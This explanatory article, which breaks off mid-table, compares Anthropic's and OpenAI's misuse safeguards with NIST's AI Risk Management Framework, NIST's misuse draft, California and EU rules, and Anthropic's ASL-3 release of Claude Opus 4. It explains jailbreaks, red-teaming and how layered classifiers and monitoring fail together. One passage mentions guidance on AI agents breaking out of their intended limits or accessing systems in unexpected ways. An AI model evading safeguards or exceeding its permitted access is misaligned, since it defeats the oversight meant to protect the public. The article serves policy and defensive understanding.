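# Deployment safeguards at Anthropic and OpenAI as risk mitigation under the NIST AI Risk Management Framework

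## NIST's four risk responses and the safeguards around frontier models

Deployment safeguards are the protections a developer places around an AI model while other people use it. Anthropic and OpenAI offer their most capable models as hosted models, which they keep on computers they control and let customers reach through a website, app or programming interface. To guard against misuse, the companies filter requests and answers, watch for patterns of abuse, ban accounts, restrict some capabilities to vetted users and fix weaknesses as people find them. They worry most about misuse that could do severe harm, such as getting help with a biological weapon or a large cyberattack.

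Anthropic and OpenAI each have a written standard for judging whether safeguards are strong enough for a model with a given dangerous capability. Anthropic's ASL-3 Deployment Standard of 2025 requires that a model withstand persistent attempts at misuse. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework ties its requirements to two capability thresholds, High and Critical.

An organisation that faces a serious risk can mitigate, transfer, avoid or accept it. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the standards agency within the US Department of Commerce, uses these four established risk-management terms in its AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF). Calling a safeguard mitigation implies that the risk has gone down, whereas accepting a risk means deciding to live with it, and a single release can involve both.

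### The AI Risk Management Framework

NIST wrote the framework under the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020 and released it on 26 January 2023. More than 240 organisations from industry, academia, civil society and government contributed over 18 months, according to *AI Risk Management Framework*, the overview page of NIST's AI resource centre. The framework, published as *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), is voluntary guidance for organisations of any size in any sector. Its language is general because it has to apply both to a hospital that buys a scheduling tool and to a company that trains a frontier model, one of the most capable models of its time.

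NIST defines risk as a combination of an event's probability and the magnitude of its consequences. A safeguard can therefore reduce risk by making a harm less likely or less severe.

NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) divides AI risk management into four functions. Govern concerns the organisation itself, including its policies, lines of responsibility and attitude to risk; one of its outcomes makes executive leadership responsible for decisions about the risks of development and deployment. Under Map, the organisation identifies risks in context, estimates the likelihood and size of each impact, and makes a first decision on whether to proceed. Measure covers testing and tracking. Under Manage, the organisation prioritises the risks it has found, responds to them and continues to monitor them. NIST expects organisations to move back and forth between the functions rather than follow a fixed order,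 and it does not intend the outcomes as a checklist.

Much of the Measure work on frontier model misuse consists of red-teaming and measuring uplift. In red-teaming, people or programs try to defeat the safeguards. They look above all for jailbreaks, which are prompting strategies that get a model to give help it is supposed to refuse. A universal jailbreak works on most questions in a domain rather than just one, which makes it far more useful to someone who needs help with every step of a long project. Uplift is how much better someone does at a harmful task with the model than with the tools they would otherwise have. In a simple uplift study, one group uses the model and the internet, a comparison group uses only the internet, and researchers compare their results on the same task. If the comparison group has better tools, the study will find less uplift from the same model.

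NIST is still working on guidance for both. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin et al., 2026), a draft written for the agency, sets out terms for attacks on AI systems and their mitigations, with comments due by 18 December 2026. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announces a first public draft on uplift, with comments open until 22 February. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", which the agency's recent publications use in place of "AI". NIST's topic page *Super intelligence* (2017), edited in September 2026, still lists the framework as the AI Risk Management Framework.

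In mid-2026, NIST's home page for the framework, *AI Risk Management Framework*, offered version 1.0 for download and carried a notice that a revision was under way. Several blogs refer to an "AI RMF 2.0", but NIST's pages show neither a finished second version nor a public draft of one. NIST changes the first digit only for a major revision, so a smaller update would be version 1.1.

One part of the revision is public. In a note above its *Executive Summary* (2023), the online copy of the framework's opening pages, NIST says the White House told it in the July 2025 AI Action Plan to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. Diversity appears in Govern and Map, but none of the three subjects appears in the Manage outcomes, so a revision limited to these removals would not change the four risk responses. NIST has also added supplements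 to the framework, including a 2024 profile on generative AI and an April 2026 concept note for a profile on critical infrastructure.

### The Manage outcomes

Eight of Manage's thirteen outcomes bear directly on the release of a hosted model. Under Manage 1.1, an organisation determines whether the system achieves its purposes and whether development or deployment should proceed. NIST's *Manage*, a page of the Playbook of suggested actions that accompanies the framework, describes the standard practice as a formal weighing of negative risks against benefits. Manage 1.1 is listed first, but for a frontier model the decision belongs after the steps in Manage 1.3 and 1.4, because a developer can hardly weigh the risks of a release before it knows how well its protections work.

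The four responses come from Manage 1.3, which calls for an organisation to develop, plan and document a response to each high-priority risk. The options "can include" mitigating, transferring, avoiding or accepting the risk. NIST does not rank the four, match them to types of risk or require an organisation to choose only one.

Under Manage 1.4, the organisation documents the residual risks to "downstream acquirers" of the system and to its end users. A downstream acquirer of a hosted model might be a firm that builds a tutoring app on it. The wording of Manage 1.4 suits faulty products better than misuse, because if someone uses a model to help make a poison, the end user is the attacker and the victim may never have used the system. Elsewhere in the framework, NIST says that residual risk also falls on "affected individuals and communities".

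Two outcomes concern events after release. Manage 2.3 calls for procedures to respond to and recover from a previously unknown risk, such as a newly discovered jailbreak. Manage 2.4 calls for mechanisms, with named responsibilities, to supersede, disengage or deactivate a system whose performance or results do not match its intended use. In the Playbook, NIST lists circumstances that may make this necessary, including a risk that exceeds the organisation's tolerance, a risk it lacks the capacity to mitigate, and an impending danger it cannot fix in time. Deactivation can be temporary or limited to one component, so a developer might disable a model's web-browsing tool or send some requests to an older model while it investigates. NIST also advises organisations to preserve materials for forensic and legal review, and to set criteria for putting a component back into service.

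The remaining three outcomes deal with routine work. Manage 4.1 covers monitoring after deployment, including user feedback, appeals, incident response and decommissioning. For this outcome, the Playbook recommends red-teaming on a set schedule, checking how effective the exercises are, and sharing near-misses and attack patterns with organisations that run similar systems. Under Manage 4.2, the organisation builds measurable improvements into its updates. Under Manage 4.3, it tells those concerned, including affected communities, about incidents and errors, and follows a documented process for tracking and recovering from them. In NIST's view, a useful account would explain how the organisation found the error, whether it has fixed it and how the fix can reach everyone affected.

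It is uncertain how many organisations could do this well. On 14 May 2026, NIST held a workshop on AI incidents, including misuse, with more than 400 participants. Its bulletin on the results, *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), lists several areas for future work: resources to help model developers prepare for incidents, collecting evidence, sharing information, and dividing responsibility more clearly among developers, deployers and users. These are basic parts of Manage 2.3 and 4.3, and NIST still listed them as future work more than three years after it released the framework.

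### Mitigating, transferring, avoiding and accepting

The framework names the four responses without defining them. FedVTE, a US government online training service, and NIST's glossary for its security publications give plain definitions. The glossary's entry for *risk response* adds "sharing" to the list. It also covers risks to individuals, other organisations and the nation, as well as to the organisation making the decision.

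Mitigating a risk means reducing the likelihood or size of the harm while still going ahead with the activity. NIST's glossary entry for *risk mitigation* refers to "risk-reducing controls/countermeasures", and the FedVTE course describes mitigation as applying a safeguard. Suppose a developer runs a chatbot that can discuss chemistry. The developer adds a classifier, a separate model that labels requests or answers as harmful or harmless, and uses it to block instructions for making nerve agents. Students can still ask about reaction rates, but it is harder to use the chatbot to make a weapon. Under NIST's definition, a control counts as mitigation only if it reduces risk.

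Transfer shifts responsibility for a risk to a third party, and insurance is the usual example. A developer of a hosted model might sell access to the firm with the tutoring app under a contract that requires the firm to screen its users and pay any claims. The contract shifts financial responsibility immediately, but the chance of a harmful answer falls only if the firm screens its users better than the developer would have. Transfer is therefore a weak response to the gravest kinds of misuse, because an insurer can compensate injured people but cannot bear their injuries for them.

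An organisation avoids a risk when it removes the exposure altogether. A developer that decides not to release a model avoids the risks of releasing it, and a developer that releases the model without a tool for operating laboratory equipment avoids the risk from that tool. Leaving out the tool only mitigates the risk from the model as a whole, however, because people can still ask the model for advice. Whether a decision counts as avoidance or mitigation therefore depends on how broadly the activity is defined.

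Acceptance means continuing to operate with the risk in place. It typically does not reduce the risk, as FedVTE points out, but an organisation may accept a risk after another action has reduced it to an acceptable level. Frontier model developers ordinarily follow this sequence. For example, red-teamers find that a chemistry classifier misses a small share of harmful requests, the developer improves it, and an executive approves the release although some misses remain. The developer has mitigated the risk and accepted what is left, even if no one records the decision as acceptance. NIST's Playbook, however, asks organisations to document both their risk tolerance decisions and their risk acceptance procedures.

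### Two definitions of residual risk

How much risk a developer accepts depends on what counts as residual risk, which NIST defines in two ways. Section 1.2.3 of the framework uses the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) definition, "risk remaining after risk treatment", where treatment means choosing and carrying out a response. Manage 1.4 defines residual risks as "the sum of all unmitigated risks".

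The ISO definition of residual risk and a literal reading of Manage 1.4 agree when a protection either works completely or does not exist, but they can differ when it works partly. Let *r* be the size of a risk before treatment, and *e* the fraction of it that a protection removes, from 0 (no effect) to 1 (complete). Under the ISO definition, a system's residual risk is the sum of *r* × (1 − *e*) over all its risks. On a literal reading of Manage 1.4, it is the sum of *r* over only the unmitigated risks.

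A hypothetical model poses two risks, measured in arbitrary units of expected harm per year. Help with chemical weapons accounts for 100 units before safeguards, and a classifier removes 95 per cent of that. Harassing messages account for 10 units and have no safeguard.

| Risk | Before treatment | Share removed | Residual, ISO definition | Residual, Manage 1.4 read literally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
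| Chemical weapons help | 100 | 95% | 5 | 0 |
| Harassing messages | 10 | 0% | 10 | 10 |
| Total | 110 | | 15 | 10 |

The literal reading drops the weapons risk from the total because the developer has mitigated it. The 5 units it leaves out could represent a small chance of a great many deaths. A more generous reader could take "unmitigated risks" to include the unmitigated part of each risk, and then both definitions give 15.

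NIST's Playbook suggests that organisations mark which residual risks they have accepted, transferred or subjected to "minimal mitigation". A risk with only a weak safeguard should therefore still be marked. But NIST does not say how minimal mitigation differs from ordinary mitigation, and few people would call a 95 per cent reduction minimal.

The Playbook is stricter than the ISO definition on transferred risk because it counts that risk as residual. A developer with good insurance could read the ISO definition as permission to treat the risk as gone, at least from its own accounts.

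The ISO definition is better for safeguards that work only partly, and it fits the rest of the framework better. Under Measure 2.6, an outcome in the Measure function, a developer demonstrates before deployment that residual negative risk does not exceed its risk tolerance. If a risk no longer counted as residual once any substantial protection was in place, a developer could pass that test by installing a protection without finding out how often it fails.

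### Risk tolerance and the point at which to stop

Risk tolerance is an organisation's readiness to bear risk in pursuit of its objectives. NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023), the online version of the framework's first section, states that the AI RMF does not prescribe risk tolerance. Organisations should follow the laws, regulations and professional norms that apply to them, and where no guidelines exist they should "define reasonable risk tolerance". NIST concedes that a risk management framework may not yet be readily applicable where the problem of specifying a tolerance remains unsolved.

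A few paragraphs later, NIST says that if a system presents unacceptable negative risk, development and deployment "should cease in a safe manner" until the organisation can manage the risk sufficiently. Its three examples of unacceptable risk are imminent significant negative impacts, severe harms that are already occurring, and catastrophic risks.

It is unclear how far this passage limits a developer's freedom to set its own risk tolerance. It could be read as a minimum standard under which no company, whatever its tolerance, should keep deploying a system that presents a catastrophic risk. The examples fit this reading because they describe harm to the world and don't mention the company's objectives. But the framework is voluntary, so the developer decides how to apply the terms "unacceptable" and "sufficiently". A company can agree that catastrophic risks require a halt and still conclude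 that its safeguards have brought the risk below that level. The decision to stop and the decision to release therefore both depend on evidence about how well the safeguards work and how much harm could result if they fail.

NIST's definition of risk tolerance is also weak in cases of misuse, because it refers to an organisation's readiness to bear a risk, while most of the harm from a successful biological attack would fall on people outside the organisation. The developer would be accepting the risk on their behalf. NIST asks developers to consult affected communities at several points but gives those communities no veto.

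### Five protections around a hosted model

NIST's general guidance on Manage barely addresses the particular safeguards that Anthropic and OpenAI use. The closest match is the Playbook's list of suggested controls, which includes authentication, throttling (limiting how fast someone can send requests) and rules that restrict a system's outputs in certain contexts. The companies' protections fall into five groups.

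During a conversation, an input classifier checks a request before the main model answers, and an output classifier checks the answer, in some designs while the model is still producing it. The developer chooses how sensitive to make these classifiers. A stricter setting blocks more harmful exchanges but also more harmless ones, such as a toxicologist's ordinary questions.

Usage monitoring covers many conversations over a longer period. Automated tools flag suspicious patterns, which staff may then review. Monitoring can reveal that someone has split a dangerous project into innocent-looking questions that would each pass a classifier, but often only after the model has answered some of them.

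Account enforcement is what a developer does about users it catches misusing its models. It can warn, restrict or ban them, or report them to the authorities. How well this works depends on how easily a banned user can come back under another name.

Trusted access gives vetted users capabilities or looser safeguards that the general public does not get. A vaccine researcher or a network defender may need answers that a classifier blocks for everyone else. This lets a developer keep strict settings for the public while interfering less with legitimate work, but it adds the risk that an impostor passes the vetting or a thief takes over a vetted account.

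Rapid patching means fixing jailbreaks discovered after release. The developer might retrain a classifier on examples of the new attack or change the model itself. A patch shortens how long a jailbreak is useful but does not affect answers attackers have already obtained.

These protections reinforce one another. If a classifier blocks 95 per cent of an attacker's attempts, and each attempt is independent of the others, an attacker who tries 20 times has a 64 per cent chance of getting through at least once (1 − 0.95²⁰). If the developer also closes the account after the third blocked attempt, and the attacker cannot open another, that chance falls to about 14 per cent (1 − 0.95³). The blocking rate alone is therefore a poor measure of how far the risk has fallen.

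Real attackers learn from failed attempts, share what works and open new accounts. The layers can also fail together: if monitoring relies on the classifier's flags, a jailbreak that gets past the classifier may also escape monitoring. A developer that wants to know its residual risk therefore has to test the layers together as well as separately.

All five protections depend on the developer controlling the computers that run the model. Every request to a hosted model passes through the developer's systems, where the developer can inspect, record or refuse it, or connect it to an account. However, NIST notes that organisations that develop AI systems often lack information about how people may use them. A developer that sells access to an app maker may also see the requests but still not know who typed them.

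A developer loses most of these safeguards when it makes a model's weights downloadable. The weights are the numbers the model learned in training, and anyone with a copy and suitable hardware can run the model privately and leave out the classifier. The developer receives no logs, has no account to close and cannot patch or withdraw someone else's copy, so it cannot carry out the deactivation in Manage 2.4.

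Some measures are still available when a model's weights can be downloaded. A developer can vet people before they download the weights, attach licence terms, or keep dangerous material out of the training data. It can also train the model to refuse harmful requests, although a user with the weights can undo the refusals with further training. A company that hosts someone else's downloadable model may add its own classifiers, but an attacker can run the model elsewhere. The decision whether to release the weights is therefore much closer to a final choice between avoiding the risk and accepting it. The same would be true of a hosted model if somebody stole its weights, so the five protections depend on the security of the computers that hold the model.

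## What NIST and the law ask of developers on misuse

Two later NIST documents go beyond the general guidance of the AI Risk Management Framework. One is a profile on generative AI, and the other is a draft on the misuse of foundation models, the large general-purpose models that developers adapt to many tasks. California and the European Union have since placed duties on frontier developers, and in 2026 six companies made voluntary commitments to the White House. These texts differ in how much detail they give about safeguards, but nearly all let the developer judge whether its safeguards are good enough.

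### The Generative AI Profile

NIST released the Generative AI Profile (NIST AI 600-1) on 26 July 2024. A profile applies the framework to a particular technology or setting. This one covers twelve risks that generative AI creates or worsens, including easier access to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) information and easier cyberattacks. For each risk, NIST suggests actions under the framework's numbered outcomes.

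Under Manage 1.3, the outcome on risk responses, NIST suggests in its profile that developers consider releasing a model in stages and document the trade-offs behind any risk within their tolerance. They should mitigate, transfer or avoid risks that exceed it. The profile does not list acceptance as a response to these risks, so a developer that follows it may accept one only after bringing it within tolerance. The framework is less strict and lists all four responses without conditions. NIST also suggests monitoring how robust the controls are, for example through red-teaming and user feedback.

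The actions under Manage 2 mostly concern failures. NIST asks developers to compare the model's outputs with their risk tolerance, keep plans for incident response and recovery, and set criteria for deactivating a system. Under Manage 4, it asks them to monitor the system after deployment, especially for CBRN and cyber risks, and to keep records of errors and near-misses. NIST also suggests content filters, including ones that use a second machine-learning model to flag inputs and outputs, but it puts them under Manage 3.2, which covers pre-trained models that an organisation builds on. Its examples are mainly sexual abuse imagery and other harmful content rather than weapons.

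A developer could use the profile to check that it has a filter, a monitoring team and a plan for shutting the model down. The profile would help much less in deciding whether the filter works well enough, because NIST doesn't specify what blocking rate to reach, how much red-teaming to do or how much uplift is acceptable.

### Seven objectives for managing misuse

The U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) is much closer to what frontier developers do. The document, NIST AI 800-1, is a voluntary guideline in its second draft. The institute was NIST's centre for work on advanced AI. A "dual-use" model can do useful work but could also seriously threaten public safety. According to NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, more than 70 experts commented on the first draft of July 2024, and the institute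 then added long appendices on chemical and biological misuse and on cyber misuse.

The draft has seven objectives:

1. **Identify potential misuse risk.** Before training, the developer works out who might misuse the model, what steps they would take and what harm could follow.
2. **Plan to manage misuse risk.** The developer matches the capabilities it expects to the safeguards they would need, and budgets time and money for them.
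3. **Protect the model from unauthorised access.** If theft would add to the risk, the developer secures the weights against outsiders and its own staff.
4. **Measure misuse risk.** The developer tests what the model can do and has red-teamers attack the safeguards.
5. **Mitigate misuse risk before deployment.** The developer installs safeguards, estimates the residual risk and decides how, or whether, to release the model.
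6. **Monitor and respond to misuse.** The developer watches for abuse, handles incidents and rewards people who report weaknesses.
7. **Disclose misuse risk management practices.** The developer publishes regular transparency reports and shares verified cases of misuse.

For the first objective, the institute recommends estimating the likelihood and impact of each kind of misuse. This is hard for cybercrime, where a model might contribute to thousands of small attacks, so in the cyber appendix the institute suggests starting from the harm that already occurs and estimating how much the model would add. Suppose a type of online fraud costs $10 billion a year and an unprotected model would increase that by 2 per cent, an added risk of $200 million a year. If safeguards prevented three quarters of the increase, $50 million would remain.

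The estimate depends on the evidence for that "three quarters", and the U.S. AI Safety Institute acknowledges that such evidence can be weak. It describes safeguards as "often underdeveloped and brittle" and notes that few techniques exist for judging them under real-world conditions. To compensate, it recommends that the red team know at least as much about the safeguards as an attacker would, and that the developer compare the team's time, skills and resources with an attacker's. If the attacker has the advantage, the developer can make the red team's job easier, for instance by giving it extra access or splitting a complex task into parts. A failed attack by a team with that help is better evidence that the safeguards work than a failed attack by a less capable team without it.

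### The safeguards in NIST's draft

The draft includes all five protections that Anthropic and OpenAI place around their hosted models, though sometimes under different names.

| Protection | Suggestions in NIST AI 800-1 |
|---|---|
| Input and output classifiers | Run misuse classifiers around the model, with human review where appropriate, and block or modify unsafe requests and answers |
| Usage monitoring | Scan with cheap automated tools, have people check the results, and test the detection system by red-teaming |
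| Account enforcement | Require user accounts, and restrict users who misuse the model or try to get around its safeguards |
| Trusted access | Limit high-risk versions or features to lower-risk users, and give verified defenders early access |
| Rapid patching | Plan how to strengthen safeguards after misuse, pay outsiders who find flaws, and protect good-faith researchers from legal action |

The institute also suggests measures that work on the model itself, such as filtering dangerous material out of the training data and training the model to refuse harmful requests. Others take place outside the company, such as helping firms that sell synthetic DNA screen their orders, so that someone who gets dangerous advice from a model still can't buy the materials.

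In the chemical and biological appendix, the level of access depends on the balance between benefit and harm. Help with reviewing scientific literature has many legitimate uses, so basic identity checks and monitoring may be enough. Laboratory troubleshooting has serious beneficial and harmful uses, and the institute suggests also checking that the user belongs to a recognised institution. Help with spreading an agent has very few legitimate uses and may call for highly restricted access. The institute thinks basic access restrictions and identity checks can manage many of these risks by keeping out unsophisticated actors. It also warns that safeguards may need to be highly effective from the first day because the harm could be so severe, so a developer could not rely on rapid patching to make up for weak ones.

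Cyber misuse is harder to identify by subject. A request to find a flaw in a program looks much the same whether it comes from the program's owner or an attacker, so a classifier that blocks one will often block the other. NIST therefore suggests monitoring accounts over time and giving verified defenders access to a model before its public release. It expects this head start to have limits because many organisations are slow to install fixes and some old systems can no longer receive them.

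The draft uses "mitigation" more loosely than the AI RMF does. Its table of example mitigations includes discontinuing a model that shows extreme misuse risk and delaying development when no available safeguard is sufficient. Under the framework, both count as avoiding a risk. The looser usage is harmless in a list of options, but it makes a developer's record of its decision unclear, because "we mitigated the risk" could mean that the company released the model behind a classifier or that it never released the model.

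### When to deploy under the draft

The fifth objective comes closest to a test for release. Under it, the developer should first install safeguards in proportion to the risk, and gather evidence that they work before relying on them. The developer should then estimate the residual risk of the planned deployment, taking into account how many people will have access and how much they will be able to do. If it cannot manage that risk adequately, it should decide whether to modify or delay the deployment, for example by adding a safeguard, testing for longer or releasing the model to fewer people.

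The institute also suggests a "margin of safety", a buffer in case the risk after release is higher than the developer measured beforehand. If *R* is the measured residual risk, *m* the margin and *T* the developer's tolerance, a cautious rule would be to deploy only when *R* + *m* ≤ *T*. For example, a developer that measures a residual risk of 5 units and tolerates 8 would release the model if it used no margin. If it adds a margin of 4 because the red team had two weeks and attackers will have months to find jailbreaks, the total is 9 and it has to delay the release. The institute recommends a larger margin when the harm is more severe or the estimate less certain, and both are typical of biological misuse.

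However, the developer chooses *T* and *m* and also measures *R*. In the draft, NIST asks the developer to document why it considered the risk adequately managed, including that the risk fell within its own tolerance. This record is useful to an auditor or a board because it makes it harder for the company to raise its tolerance unnoticed before a launch. Two companies with the same model and test results could still reach opposite decisions. The Center for AI Policy's *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* (2025), a submission from an advocacy group, asked NIST to add risk thresholds.

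NIST has not published a final version of the U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Guidelines* (2024). A year after comments closed on 15 March 2025, the document's page still listed it as a second public draft, and NIST's news list for the institute's successor showed nothing newer on it in June 2026. The draft also lost part of its legal basis when President Trump revoked President Biden's Executive Order 14110, which it cites, five days after the draft came out. As of late 2026, it is best treated as detailed but unfinished advice.

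Meanwhile, NIST has turned to a related problem. The institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and by October 2026 it was the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Under that name it co-wrote *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) with the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. The ten voluntary practices deal with AI agents that break out of their intended limits during training or evaluation. The three agencies define such an incident as one in which nobody, including an attacker, told the agent to take the action, so the definition excludes jailbreaking a model to plan a cyberattack.

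### Berkeley's profile for foundation models

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, have written their own profile for the developers of these models, the *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025). It builds on the AI RMF and on ISO/IEC 23894, an international standard for managing AI risk. In version 1.1, the researchers read Manage 1.3 as a call for risk-reducing controls throughout a model's life, including independent audits, increasing a model's scale in steps, red-teaming and staged release.

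Their advice on when not to deploy starts earlier, with Map 1.5, the outcome on risk tolerance. Developers should set thresholds for unacceptable risk in advance, and the researchers repeat NIST's recommendation to stop safely when a system poses catastrophic risks. They are most specific about downloadable models. A developer should first offer access through its own systems and hold back the weights until it has enough confidence in its risk management, including for misuse, though the developer still judges how much confidence is enough.

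### California and the European Union

These documents are voluntary, but a law can give them some force by requiring companies to disclose how they use them. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, signed in September 2025, applies such a requirement to large frontier developers, broadly those with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models above a set amount of computation. Each must publish a framework describing how it incorporates national and international standards and industry best practices. The framework must also describe how the developer sets thresholds for catastrophic capabilities, applies mitigations, and reviews whether those mitigations are adequate when deciding whether to deploy a model.

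The Act requires a developer to follow its published framework, but it does not set a blocking rate or list required safeguards. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a violation. The Act also forbids materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk. A company that wrote "we apply Manage 1.3 of the NIST framework to each high-priority risk" would be making a claim the state could check. The law therefore gives developers some reason to promise little, because a vague framework is safer for them, though it gives the public less information.

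The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is more specific than the AI RMF. Signing is voluntary, but it gives companies a recognised way to show that they meet their binding duties under the EU AI Act. Anthropic and OpenAI have both signed. The code's safety chapter commits them to mitigations that are appropriate and sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure, such as jailbreaking. Its examples include monitoring and filtering inputs and outputs, training a model to refuse some requests, and limiting access to vetted users. The code is therefore a clearer official endorsement of the companies' methods than the AI RMF is.

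Signatories must also define in advance what makes a systemic risk acceptable, include a safety margin, and proceed only if they find the risk acceptable. If it isn't, their options include restricting or withdrawing the model. This comes close to a duty to avoid a risk when mitigation has failed. But each company proposes its own criteria for acceptability, and words like "appropriate" and "sufficiently" are open to interpretation. The European regulator can dispute a company's judgment, an outside check that NIST's guidance lacks.

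### OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* serves as the company's published framework under the California Act and as a public summary of the one it maintains under the EU code. OpenAI (2026) announced it on 28 May and said its older Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. The new framework covers cyber offence, CBRN, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The severe harms it addresses include a single incident that kills more than 50 people or causes $1 billion in property losses.

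For CBRN and cyber risks, OpenAI sorts models into three tiers by what they can do. A model reaches the second CBRN tier if it gives people with only a basic technical background meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. It reaches the second cyber tier if it removes the bottlenecks that keep small groups from running large-scale attacks. The third CBRN tier covers models that can help create highly dangerous new biological threats, and the third cyber tier covers models that can attack well-defended systems with little or no human involvement.

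OpenAI's baseline for the second CBRN tier is the set of tools available in 2021. In its draft, NIST asks developers to measure a model's added risk against whatever attackers can already use, including existing models. If novices succeeded at a dangerous task in 10 per cent of attempts with 2021 tools, and each of four successive models raised that figure by 5 percentage points, every model would add 5 points over its predecessor, but the fourth would add 20 over the 2021 baseline. NIST's baseline is better for estimating what one more release would change, while OpenAI's is better for showing how much a series of small increases has added up to.

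OpenAI's framework explicitly allows for accepting residual risk. The company considers the scale and probability of harm, whether its safeguards are sufficient, and what safety margin is appropriate. It has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. If the residual risk is too high, OpenAI does not deploy the model unless further mitigations reduce the risk to an acceptable level. If the risk is acceptable, the company documents why, along with foreseeable conditions under which that justification might fail. In the AI RMF's terms, OpenAI mitigates the risk, then either accepts what is left or avoids it by not deploying.

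The framework does not define "acceptable". Its tiers describe a model's capabilities, but OpenAI does not set a required level of protection for each one. A reader can learn that a model has reached the second CBRN tier without learning how many jailbreaks its classifiers are allowed to miss. Harmful manipulation has no tiers. OpenAI thinks monitoring after release may suit that risk better than testing beforehand, but that approach would leave the company with little measurement of the residual risk at launch.

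OpenAI names the AI RMF once, in a list of standards that inform its approach, and does not connect any safeguard to a NIST outcome. A fuller mapping would put classifiers and access limits under Manage 1.3, evidence that residual risk is within tolerance under Measure 2.6, and disclosure of the remaining risk under Manage 1.4. Outsiders could then spot a missing test or an unrecorded decision to accept risk much more easily, though the mapping would not prove that the safeguards work.

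OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations on the decision, and the board of the company's Irish subsidiary oversees systemic risk for EU purposes. Outside experts "may" contribute, whereas the EU code generally calls for independent evaluators to test a model unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company cannot find qualified people. OpenAI says it will consider every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models. It also provides for an update if a serious incident or a change in capability undermines the case for accepting the risk.

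### The White House Accord

The newest commitments date from September 2026, when Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord with the White House. The accord covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the administration was weighing whether to make it binding.

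The dates followed on 3 December. According to the White House, as reported by Reuters in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, each company is to set up its own team and bring in an outside auditor to "monitor model safety" by 31 December 2026. By the same day, the companies are to announce a process for putting internal controls in place. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies also aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by then. Stan (2026) pointed out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

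It is unclear how much of this work will concern misuse. "Model safety" could include whether a biological classifier withstands jailbreaks, but the White House described the controls as monitoring the alignment of models so that they do not access digital systems "in unexpected ways". Such controls address agents that exceed their instructions, as does the October guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA. A company could have excellent controls of this kind and still have a weak defence against a user who asks for help with a pathogen.

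The accord's minimum standards are also internal, and the announced terms don't tie them to the AI RMF or to the unfinished misuse draft. An auditor assessing misuse safeguards will probably have to start from each company's own standard. Anthropic published one and applied it to a model release in May 2025.

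## Anthropic's ASL-3 Deployment Standard and the release of Claude Opus 4

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it did not know whether the model was dangerous enough to need the company's stricter safeguards. It applied them anyway, because its own rules require stricter safeguards unless it can show that a model doesn't need them.

Those rules were in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.2 of which took effect on 14 May. The policy matches dangerous capabilities with sets of safeguards called AI Safety Levels (ASLs). All of Anthropic's earlier models had run under ASL-2, which includes a usage policy, training to refuse harmful requests, and channels for reporting vulnerabilities. ASL-3 adds a Deployment Standard against misuse and a Security Standard against theft of the model's weights. A model reaches the CBRN-3 threshold, and needs both standards,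 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to create or obtain CBRN weapons and deploy them. If Anthropic cannot show that a model is far enough below this threshold, it must act as though the model has crossed it.

### Why Opus 4 came under the standard

Anthropic could show this for its previous leading model, Claude Sonnet 3.7. Opus 4 did clearly better than Sonnet 3.7 on some proxy tasks, which are safer stand-ins for weapons work, according to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). Some outside red-teamers also found it qualitatively different from any model they had tested. Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model of the same generation, improved less and stayed under the ASL-2 Standard.

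Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) gives figures from one of the trials. Participants had two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those who used Opus 4 with its safeguards removed scored 63 per cent on a grading rubric, plus or minus 13 points, while a control group with only the internet scored 25 per cent. The uplift was 2.53 times, below Anthropic's ASL-3 threshold of 2.8. Sonnet 4's uplift was 1.70. But an uplift of 2.8 would have meant a score of 70 per cent, well within the 13-point margin, so the trial could not show whether Opus 4 had reached the threshold. Every participant also made critical errors, which suggests that even high-scoring plans fell short of being workable.

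In TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, described the specific risk as "uplifting a novice terrorist". In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, Ho and Berg asked how Anthropic had reached its conclusion about this risk and whether biorisk evaluations capture the danger of amateurs developing bioweapons. Nine months after the release, Anthropic still reported significant uncertainty about how much risk Opus 4 posed.

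Anthropic applied the standard early because it wanted the protections working before a model definitely needed them, and it expected to find faults that only real use would reveal. It also reserved the right to remove the protections if further testing showed that Opus 4 was below the threshold. In AI RMF terms, the company chose its response to the risk before it had finished measuring it, which is reasonable when the possible harm is very large and the measurement is slow.

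### The seven criteria

The Deployment Standard requires protections that make Anthropic "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" the dangerous capability. The policy breaks this target into seven criteria. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), the redacted version of an internal document, presents the company's case for meeting them.

| Criterion | What Anthropic has to do | Main measures for Opus 4 | Closest NIST outcome |
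|---|---|---|---|
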